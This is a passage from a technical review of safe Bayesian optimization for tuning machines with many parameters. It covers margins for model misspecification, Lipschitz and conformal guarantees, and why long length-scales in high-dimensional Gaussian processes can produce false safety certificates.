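With many parameters, these uncertainties add up. Suppose the engineer knows g at the seed precisely, then moves each of 100 parameters by 0.1, one at a time, and tests each change once. Even if no parameter affects g, noise makes the measured changes about 0.04 in size on average. Covering the worst combination means adding up their sizes, which gives about 4, four times the margin at the seed. Moving many parameters in each test would be more efficient, but it would take the machine far from the certified subspace.

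It is often easier to lock a parameter at its seed value than to prove it harmless, and if it is harmless, locking it has no downside. An operator can't lock the outdoor temperature or the dust in a filter, but can track them with a sensor. The margin rule then gives an alarm threshold of l(p)/L, and the machine should stop or return to a safer setting before the shift r exceeds it.

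## What guarantee survives when the assumed structure is only roughly right?

If the assumed structure holds only approximately, an engineer can account for the model's error by subtracting a margin from every lower bound, much like the margin for distance from a modelled subspace. This margin depends on the misspecification error ε and grows with the number of parameters that change at once. Safe tests alone can't show how large ε is. Other methods need no additive or low-dimensional structure, but they certify less from each test or allow some unsafe tests.

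### Adding the model's error to the interval

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, worked out how confidence intervals have to change when the true function lies slightly outside the model. They study the optimization of f without safety constraints, but the argument applies equally to g. Suppose that some function g̃ in the kernel's RKHS has a norm of at most B and stays within ε of g everywhere:

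|g(x) − g̃(x)| ≤ ε for all x.

The smallest such ε depends on the kernel and on B. With the ordinary squared-exponential kernel, a large enough B makes ε arbitrarily small for any continuous g on a bounded region. With a first-order additive kernel, interactions between parameters can keep ε above zero however large B is. For the product x₁x₂ on the unit square, ε is at least 1/4.

A test at xᵢ then measures g̃(xᵢ) plus noise plus a systematic error mᵢ between −ε and ε. Without the systematic errors, the usual interval would hold for g̃. To see how far they can shift the posterior mean, write it as a weighted sum of the results:

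μ(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with w = (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x).

The systematic errors change this sum by at most ε·Σ|wᵢ|. For t tests, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits Σ|wᵢ| to √t·√(Σwᵢ²). The posterior variance is the sum of a squared distance between kernel bumps and the term λΣwᵢ², so √(Σwᵢ²) is at most σ(x)/√λ. The mean therefore shifts by at most ε√t·σ(x)/√λ. Adding the gap of up to ε between g̃ and g gives

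|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + ε√t/√λ)·σ(x) + ε.

If β is valid for g̃, this holds for all settings and rounds together with probability at least 1 − δ. It leads directly to a safety rule, which certifies x only if

μ(x) − (β + ε√t/√λ)·σ(x) − ε ≥ 0.

With ε = 0, this is SafeOpt's rule. The engineer can also compute the weights, because they depend only on the settings and the kernel. The engineer then only needs to subtract βσ(x) + ε(1 + Σ|wᵢ|) from the mean, and this margin is never larger than the general one.

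More tests don't remove the margin. If the engineer tests one setting many times, βσ(x) shrinks towards zero, but the general formula still subtracts almost 2ε.

### From two parameters to ten

With a first-order kernel and tests at three corners of a rectangle, the weights for predicting the fourth corner approach 1, 1 and −1 as the noise vanishes, and σ(x)/√λ approaches √3. The general formula then gives a margin of ε·√3·√3 + ε = 4ε.

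No margin smaller than 4ε would be enough. In the earlier example with two interacting gains, ε is 0.25 and the model predicts 0.6 at the unsafe corner. Subtracting 4ε gives −0.4, which is the true value.

Smaller changes need a smaller margin. An interaction −c·x₁x₂ on a square of side h has ε = ch²/4, so the margin is ch². In the example, c is 1. An engineer who knows this and has tested both single changes of size h can certify the double change up to h = 0.82, where it actually becomes unsafe. An engineer who knows only that c is at most 2 can certify it up to h = 0.61.

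The margin grows quickly with more parameters. In the earlier example with ten parameters and many small interactions, the engineer tested the seed and the ten single changes. To predict the effect of all ten changes together, the model weights each single change by 1 and the seed by −9. The sizes of these weights add up to 19, so the margin is 20ε. The general formula gives a larger margin of √11·√91·ε + ε, or about 33ε, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact only when all weights have the same size.

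The best additive approximation in this example has ε = 0.125. The table shows the lower bounds without noise:

| Parameters changed | Predicted g | Lower bound from the weights | Lower bound from the general formula | True g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.37 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −1.27 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −2.00 | −3.58 | −0.40 |

Both rules remove the 11 false certificates. But of the 1,013 safe corners, the weights certify only 176 and the general formula only 56. Even if the model were accurate to within ε = 0.03 everywhere, the margin of 20ε would be 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 predicted for all ten changes together.

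The engineer can certify more by also testing intermediate combinations of changes. For two groups of changes that don't overlap, an additive model predicts their joint effect from three tests: one of each group and one at the seed. The margin is then 4ε, however many parameters each group contains. For example, a group of three changes has g = 0.79 and a group of two has g = 0.88, and both are already certified, so the engineer can test them. The predicted value for all five changes is 0.79 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.67. Subtracting the margin of 4ε = 0.5 leaves 0.17, which certifies the combination of five changes that tests of single changes alone could not certify.

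### Why safe tests can't determine ε

Bogunovic and Krause also present an algorithm that doesn't need to know ε. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. At each step within a phase, it tests the setting with the largest standard deviation. At the end of the phase, it discards every setting whose upper bound for f is below the best lower bound, then starts the next phase with a fresh model.

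The algorithm uses ordinary intervals that ignore ε, so it may discard the best setting, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that it keeps one nearly as good. The loss per phase is at most 2ε·√((2 + 1/λ)γ), where γ is the most information that the tests in that phase could yield. The phases double in length, so 1,000 tests take only ten phases and the losses stay manageable.

This result limits regret, the total amount by which the tested settings fall short of the best one. Like Ziomek and Bou-Ammar's result on random groups, it limits only a total, so it doesn't guarantee that each test is safe. The proof also requires the algorithm to keep the standard deviation small throughout the remaining space by testing the most uncertain settings in it. At the start, these are usually the farthest from the seed, so a safe search can't test them.

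Tests confined to the certified set can show only that ε is at least a certain size. They put no upper limit on ε outside the set. For example, if the four corners of a rectangle have a contrast of 0.2, every additive function differs from g by at least 0.05 at one or more of them. A contrast of zero gives no information about corners farther away.

To show that some regret is unavoidable, Bogunovic and Krause use a function that is zero everywhere except at a single point, which tests will almost surely miss. The same construction works for safety. Let g be 0.1 everywhere except at one setting, where it is −0.1. A constant function fits the tests at all other settings perfectly, so only a margin the engineer chose in advance can prevent a false certificate.

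An upper bound on ε therefore has to come from knowledge of the machine, such as a physical limit on how strongly two gains can interact. A simulator can help if the engineer also knows how much it may differ from the real machine.

### Relying on a slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues distinguish two reasons a SafeOpt search can become unsafe. The first is choosing β by rule of thumb, such as setting it to 2. In their simulations, the resulting intervals could miss the true function by a wide margin even in fairly benign settings. The second is setting the norm bound B too low, which led to unsafe tests in more than a tenth of the runs described earlier. When they ran SafeOpt with a valid β and a correct B, it stayed safe and still performed well.

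For safety, their Lipschitz-only method needs only a slope limit L and a cap E on the measurement error, not β or B. Menn and colleagues emphasize that this guarantee is deterministic, meaning that no test is unsafe if L and E are correct. In simulations of their car's steering controller, the method performed as well as a version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints.

The cap E is a strong assumption because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If the engineer sets E to four standard deviations, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of 1,000 measurements is too high by more than E.

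With many parameters, the method's usefulness depends heavily on how tight L is. If ten parameters range from 0 to 1 and a noise-free test at the centre gives g = 1, the test certifies about three-quarters of the cube with L = 1, 0.25% with L = 2, and 0.00024% with L = 4. Noise shrinks the certified region further. With L = 4 and E = 0.2, its radius falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and its volume falls by almost 90%.

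The original method also needs a grid, so Fiedler and colleagues developed a version that looks for the next test by local search from many random starting points. They consider this version suitable for a moderate number of parameters.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another option is to keep SafeOpt's intervals but estimate B from the test results. The algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* generates 1,000 random functions that fit the results so far and calculates the norm of each. It discards the largest norms (just under 80 with the paper's settings) and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network trained on artificial functions also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only make the estimate more cautious.

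The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is like another draw from the distribution that produced the random functions' norms. The paper acknowledges that this is a form of prior knowledge about the function. Under this assumption, and with 99% confidence that the random functions were representative, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which leaves a chance of up to about 11% that it includes an unsafe test.

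The estimates did better than that in simulation, where only two of 200 were too low. The algorithm also tuned policies with one to eight parameters for six simulated machines. Each policy came from a simulation whose physics then changed, for example through wind or a thicker leg joint. The algorithm improved all six without an unsafe test. SafeOpt often violated the limits when given a low guess for the norm, and mostly stalled or explored very little when given a high one. The algorithm's 30 tests on a real pendulum with two gains were all safe.

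To handle more parameters, the algorithm also estimates separate norms in small cubes around the tested settings. A single norm for the whole space would have to account for the steepest changes, which often occur where a machine becomes unstable, and would make the search too cautious everywhere. But the search has to certify settings at the edge of the known region, where a steep drop may begin. Each cube also needs its own grid, and for the simulated robot with eight parameters, a grid with only five values per parameter had 390,625 settings.

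The paper also tested the algorithm with kernels other than the one that generated the function. The algorithm stayed safe, although the theory gives no guarantee in this case. The function had only one parameter, so there were no interactions for the kernel to miss. Norm estimation would not detect a missing interaction, because all 1,000 random functions are additive if the kernel is first-order.

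Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, base their estimate on how quickly an approximation improves. They first fit the simplest function, the one with the smallest norm, that passes through all the data. Its norm can't exceed the true norm, so finite data give only a lower bound. As the grid gets finer, this bound rises towards the true norm at a rate that the theory describes. For grids with spacing h, they fit the curve

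(norm of the fitted function)² ≈ c − c′·h^b

and use √c as the estimate. A second algorithm adds up the remaining increases as a geometric series to estimate an upper bound.

Wenzel and colleagues tried both algorithms on six functions of one parameter, with up to 513 points, and three functions of two parameters, with up to 6,561 points. Where they could calculate the true norm, the estimates were very accurate. One estimate from the second algorithm fell below the true norm, at 4.49873 for a sine wave whose true norm is 4.49880, although they write that this algorithm always gave an upper bound. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that the upper bound is still an extrapolation.

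The method needs noise-free results from a dense grid over the whole range, including settings that could be unsafe on a real machine. A simulator can provide such data, but the estimate then describes the simulator, not the real machine. With 81 values per parameter, as in the two-parameter experiments, a grid for six gains would have 282 billion points. Wenzel and colleagues therefore limit the method to a small number of parameters for now. Their theory also doesn't cover the squared-exponential kernel.

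For functions outside the RKHS, the norm of the fitted function keeps growing as the grid gets finer, which Wenzel and colleagues consider easy to detect. An interaction that a first-order kernel leaves out would also show up, but only if the engineer tested changing the interacting parameters together, which might be unsafe.

### Allowing a chosen share of unsafe tests

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's intervals according to how often they have been wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies this idea in an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP. The engineer chooses the number of tests T and the largest acceptable share α of unsafe ones. If the safety measurements are noise-free and the seed is safe, the algorithm keeps the share of unsafe tests within α for any g.

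SAFE-BOCP keeps a score s, which starts below 1. After each test, it updates the score by

s ← s + η·(e − a),

where e is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The number η sets how strongly the score reacts, and the algorithm calculates a from T, α, η and the starting score. The score determines β for the next test. A score of 0 or less gives β = 0, a score of 0.5 gives β = 0.67, and a score of 1 or more makes β infinite. With an infinite β, only the seed remains certified, so the next test is safe.

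The guarantee follows from this fallback. An unsafe test is possible only when the score is below 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 + η(1 − a). Each unsafe test raises the score, so this bound also limits the number of unsafe tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran 25 tests with α = 0.1, which allows two unsafe tests, and η = 2. If the score starts at 0, a is about 0.042. An unsafe first test raises the score to 1.92, and each safe test lowers it by 0.083. The algorithm therefore has to repeat the seed for the next 12 tests, almost half of the run.

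The search also becomes less cautious after safe tests, because they lower the score and therefore β. At β = 0, the algorithm certifies every setting whose predicted g is at least zero. Suppose the only result so far is g = 1 at the seed. With a squared-exponential kernel and a prior mean of 0, the prediction is positive everywhere, so the algorithm certifies the whole space. Starting with a score just below 1 makes the search more cautious at first, but a series of safe results still reduces β to zero.

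In simulations with a function of one parameter, SafeOpt ran no unsafe tests when its kernel and norm bound were correct, but it ran some when either was wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that SAFE-BOCP met its target in both cases. Its final setting reached 84.5% of the best possible value with the correct kernel and about 87.5% with the wrong one, compared with about 85% for SafeOpt with a correct kernel and norm bound.

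A second experiment tested SAFE-BOCP on film recommendations. Each film had 20 features, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each chosen limit, while SafeOpt missed its target of zero. A third experiment simulated a chemical reactor with two parameters and noisy measurements. When measurements are noisy, SAFE-BOCP counts a result as unsafe unless it is clearly above zero. It then meets the limit with a chosen probability if the noise is normal with a known standard deviation.

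The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of parameters grows, but the search may make less progress. A model that predicts poorly in a large space leads to more unsafe tests, and after each one the algorithm may run many tests at the seed. These experiments don't show how well the algorithm would work with many continuous machine parameters, because in the film trial it chose from a finite list.

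*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to safety limits that nobody can measure directly. For example, a new drug may have to lower a patient's blood pressure almost as much as the standard drug would have. Doctors can't observe both outcomes in the same patient, so the algorithm estimates an upper bound on the outcome under the standard drug.

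The algorithm trains a predictor on some of the earlier patients and measures its errors on the others. If the second group has 99 patients, the prediction plus the largest of their errors is an upper bound that holds with 99% probability. The algorithm then slightly lowers the permitted rate of violations to allow for the 1% chance that the bound fails.

This requires the earlier patients to be comparable with the new ones. If the new hospital treats older people, Avery and colleagues give more weight to errors for older patients. They report that the algorithm met its safety requirement on the reactor and film problems. The algorithm needs no assumption about how the treatment's parameters interact, but the weights have to reflect the differences between the earlier and new patients.

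### What the guarantees mean for 100 tests

A figure of 95% can describe very different levels of safety:

| Guarantee | Unsafe tests in a run of 100 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run is safe with probability 95% | None in at least 95% of runs | Valid kernel, norm bound and noise level; a valid ε if the model is only approximate |
| Each test is safe with probability 95% | Up to 5 on average | g is a random draw from the model |
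| At most 5% of tests are unsafe | Up to 5 in every run | A noise-free safety result after each test |
| No test is unsafe | None | Valid slope limit and cap on measurement error |

Three of the four guarantees also require a safe seed or another known safe fallback. The exception is the guarantee for each test, which HdSafeBO bases on its model alone.

If each test has exactly a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 100 tests are all safe is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In a real search, the tests are not independent, because one wrong assumption can make many of them unsafe. Unsafe tests may then cluster in a few runs, so more runs have none. An engineer can't tell from a guarantee for single tests which of these cases applies.

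The probability in SafeOpt's guarantee is taken only over measurement noise, while HdSafeBO's is taken over all the functions that are possible under the model. When the search is repeated on the same machine, the noise changes but g stays the same, so if g is unlikely under the model, every repetition may be unsafe.

A limit on the share of unsafe tests suits minor, reversible harms, such as recommending a film that the user dislikes. It counts a slight violation the same as a severe one. If a motor burns out the first time it overheats, the engineer needs a run with no violations. In a run of 25 tests, the share must then be below 4%, because one unsafe test is already 4%. Without any assumption about g, the engineer can guarantee this only by staying within the settings already known to be safe.

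## Do recent successes of simple models make these assumptions unnecessary?

Since 2024, several research groups have tuned hundreds or thousands of parameters with ordinary Gaussian processes, without additive kernels or subspaces, but their problems had no safety limits. Their models also assume that the function changes very slowly or almost linearly. An error in this assumption is more serious for the safety function g than for the objective f, because it can lead to false safety certificates rather than just worse performance.

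### Longer length-scales

*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) attributes the difficulty of optimizing many parameters to the usual choice of length-scale. The average distance between two random settings in a D-dimensional unit cube grows with √D, so under a fixed length-scale their kernel value falls towards zero as D increases. With 24 parameters and a length-scale of 0.5, even 5,000 tests spread over the cube are practically uncorrelated under the model.

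Their remedy is a prior distribution for the length-scales that shifts upwards with √D. Its most likely value is about

ℓ = 0.205·√D,

which gives 0.50 for six parameters and 2.05 for 100. The model then adjusts each parameter's length-scale to the test results.

Hvarfner and colleagues tested the ordinary model with longer length-scales on five tasks with 124 to 6,392 parameters, including the design of a car and the control of a simulated humanoid robot. They compared it with methods including the random additive kernels of Ziomek and Bou-Ammar, SAASBO, which assumes only a few parameters matter, and TuRBO, which searches small boxes that grow and shrink. The ordinary model came first on three tasks. SAASBO beat it on the car, and a subspace method with better initial tests beat it on a simulated four-legged robot. Hvarfner and colleagues still expect structured methods to do better when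 engineers know that the structure is right.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, compared ordinary models with structured methods on eleven problems with 30 to 388 parameters. With the squared-exponential kernel and a common starting value of 0.693 for the length-scales, the search did well up to 180 parameters and poorly from 200 onwards. They attribute the failures to the fitting procedure, which adjusts the length-scales by following the slope of the marginal likelihood. If the length-scales start too short, the kernel values between tests are almost zero and so is the slope, so the length-scales stay where they started. Starting at √D solved the problem and brought the results close to the best on all eleven problems. A Matérn kernel, which falls off more slowly with distance, did about as well even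 with the short starting value.

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, start the length-scales at √D/10. To make the search more local, their method also considers settings for the next test that differ from the best ones so far in about 20 parameters. Among four or five methods, it came first on the car design, second on both simulated robots and fourth on a problem with 180 parameters. They conclude that with around 1,000 parameters, good results come from searching locally and not from an accurate model.

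### Linear and isotropic models

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, go further and use a linear model, which is a first-order additive model whose parts are all straight lines. A plain linear model always chooses a setting on the edge of the allowed range, because its best prediction and its greatest uncertainty both lie there. To prevent this, they map the settings onto a sphere before applying the linear kernel.

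This model matched the best existing methods, including that of Hvarfner and colleagues, on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 parameters and 1,000 tests per run. The plain linear model failed on many of the tasks. Adding curvature through polynomials of up to fifth order hardly improved the results.

Linear models may do well because the search picks tests close together, where a straight line approximates a curved function well. To check this, Doumont and colleagues fitted models to 400 tests and predicted the next 100. The linear models usually predicted worse than a squared-exponential one when the tests were spread over the whole range, but all the models predicted about equally well when the tests came from an actual search.

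*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) replaces the separate length-scales with a single one for all parameters and leaves the rest of the method of Hvarfner and colleagues almost unchanged. On three artificial functions with 100 parameters, the single length-scale gave the better final result in 28 of 30 paired runs. Results on realistic tasks were mixed. The single length-scale did better in nine of ten runs when tuning a simulated running robot with 102 parameters, but in only two of ten on a machine-learning problem with 388.

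Tang and colleagues say the gains arise because a few tests reveal little about individual length-scales. The likelihood depends on the length-scales only through the weighted distances between pairs of tests. Ten initial tests form 45 pairs, so with more than 45 parameters, different sets of length-scales give exactly the same likelihood. But separate length-scales did better when the true ones differed by a factor of up to 199.

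### How far one safe test reaches

To see what longer length-scales mean for safety, take the seed from the earlier examples, with a noise-free value of g = 1 and β = B = 2. By the same calculation as before, it certifies every setting within a distance of 0.47ℓ:

| Parameters D | Scaled length-scale | Certified radius with ℓ = 0.5 | Certified radius with the scaled length-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
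| 6 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 0.24 | 3.06 |

These figures use the prior's most likely length-scale. On most of their benchmarks, Papenmeier and colleagues found that the fitted length-scales became even longer.

With the scaled length-scale, an engineer can change every parameter at once by almost a tenth of its range, whatever the number of parameters. With ℓ = 0.5 and 100 parameters, the largest such change is 0.024 of the range. The scaled model also certifies much larger changes to a few parameters. If the seed is at the centre of the cube, where each parameter is 0.5 from its bounds, a single test certifies moving any three of the 100 parameters to their bounds together.

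The certificate now depends on how many parameters the engineer lists. Suppose a motor has six gains and becomes unsafe when one of them changes by more than 0.4. With six parameters, the seed correctly certifies changes of up to 0.24 in that gain. If the engineer adds 94 settings that have no effect on the motor, the certified radius grows to 0.97, which covers the gain's whole range, including the unsafe changes above 0.4.

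The error is keeping B = 2. Under the longer length-scale, any function that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.4 has a norm of at least 5.2. Raising B to match would undo most of the gain, and for some functions no finite B is large enough. For example, a squared-exponential bump with a length-scale of 0.5 has a finite norm only under squared-exponential kernels with a length-scale below about 0.71. With 12 or more parameters, the scaled length-scale exceeds this limit.

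A linear model makes an even stronger assumption. Without noise, D + 1 suitable tests determine a plain linear model everywhere, and the spherical version needs one more. The intervals then have zero width at every setting, as at the fourth corner in the additive example. In the earlier example g = 1 − 0.3x₁ − 2x₂⁴, a test at x₂ = 0.1 gives 0.9998, from which a plain linear model predicts 0.998 at x₂ = 1, but the true value is −1. This function has no interactions, so a first-order additive kernel with smooth parts could represent it, but a linear kernel can't.

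### Why good search results say little about safety

None of these papers' main experiments forbids unsafe tests. The car design comes closest, because the original problem has 68 constraints, but the benchmark turns them into a penalty. Tang and colleagues, for instance, add ten times the total violation to the quantity they minimize. A search can therefore break the constraints any number of times, and the only consequence is a bad score for those tests. Many other standard benchmarks have no constraints at all. *BO4Mob* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of traffic problems, makes this point about common test functions.

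The explanations for these successes also give little support to certificates. If a search succeeds because it stays near good settings, the model only has to rank nearby settings roughly correctly. But a certificate needs a valid lower bound on g at every setting the search might test, including those where g starts to fall steeply.

A safe search also starts near known settings. If a model is accurate only near them, that is a reason to cap the size of each step, as HdSafeBO does with its cube around the best safe setting. But much of the protection then comes from the cap, and the search gives up the large certified region that made long length-scales attractive. A capped step can also still reach a steep drop.

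The ambiguity that Tang and colleagues describe matters more for safety than for performance. Suppose an engineer tests the seed and a second setting with two gains raised by 0.3 each, and both tests give g = 1 without noise. A model with a length-scale of 0.5 for both gains fits these results exactly as well as one with 0.365 for the first gain and 1.414 for the second. With β = 2, the lower bound for raising only the second gain by 0.5 is −0.45 in the first model and 0.30 in the second, so the engineer can't tell from the data whether that change is safe.

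Assuming a single shared length-scale removes the ambiguity, but it isn't always cautious. If the true length-scales are 0.365 and 1.414, a shared value of 0.5 allows changes of up to 0.24 in the first gain to be certified from the seed, whereas the true values allow only 0.17.

### Could g really be that smooth?

A safety function g with many parameters may well change slowly in each of them. If g depends on the average of all D parameters, its steepest slope falls in proportion to 1/√D, which matches the assumption behind the scaled length-scale. Hvarfner and colleagues similarly describe their model as assuming that each parameter has a fairly small effect. This assumption is less plausible if g is sensitive to only a few of the parameters.

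An engineer can compare the assumption with what they know about the machine. With 100 parameters, the scaled length-scale and B = 2, no single parameter can change g by more than about 0.95 over its whole range. If a data sheet or a past accident shows that one parameter can change g by more than that, the model is wrong. To support the assumption, the engineer would need to know that no parameter or combination of parameters has a stronger effect than the model allows.

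An engineer can test the certificates directly by running the safe search in a simulator, drawing certified settings at random and computing the true g at each one. If 300 such settings are all safe, the share of false certificates is below 1% with 95% confidence. The settings the search would choose next need a separate check, because a search for higher performance often moves towards the safety limit. The result applies to the real machine only as far as the simulator resembles it.

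Long fitted length-scales are much weaker evidence. Papenmeier and colleagues drew a random function of 50 parameters with a true length-scale of 1 and fitted a model whose prior favoured 1/3. Even after 1,000 tests, the fitted length-scale stayed close to 1/3. This error would make a safe search too cautious, but a prior that favours long length-scales could make it not cautious enough.

The benchmarks may also be unusually simple. By one measure, Papenmeier and colleagues found that only about 31 of the 124 car parameters and 69 of the 180 parameters in another popular benchmark had much influence on the objective. The remaining parameters had long length-scales. Some of them could still matter for safety, like the cooling fan in the pump example.

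### Most hardware trials tune few parameters

Researchers usually study problems with hundreds of parameters in simulation. The largest problem in BO4Mob is to estimate the traffic between 10,100 pairs of zones in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a single simulation takes about 11 hours.

Stenger and colleagues found that trials on hardware rarely tune as many as ten parameters. They reviewed 110 studies published up to 2025, mainly in leading robotics and control venues. Of these studies, 57 used the basic form of Bayesian optimization, with a single objective and no unknown constraints. Safe exploration was among the three most popular extensions. Of the 110 studies, 26 were done on laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones.

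Scaling the length-scale with √D makes little difference at this size. It does not change the certified region for the motor's six gains. With ten parameters, it makes the region certified from the seed 13 times as large, but that region is still only about 0.002% of the cube.
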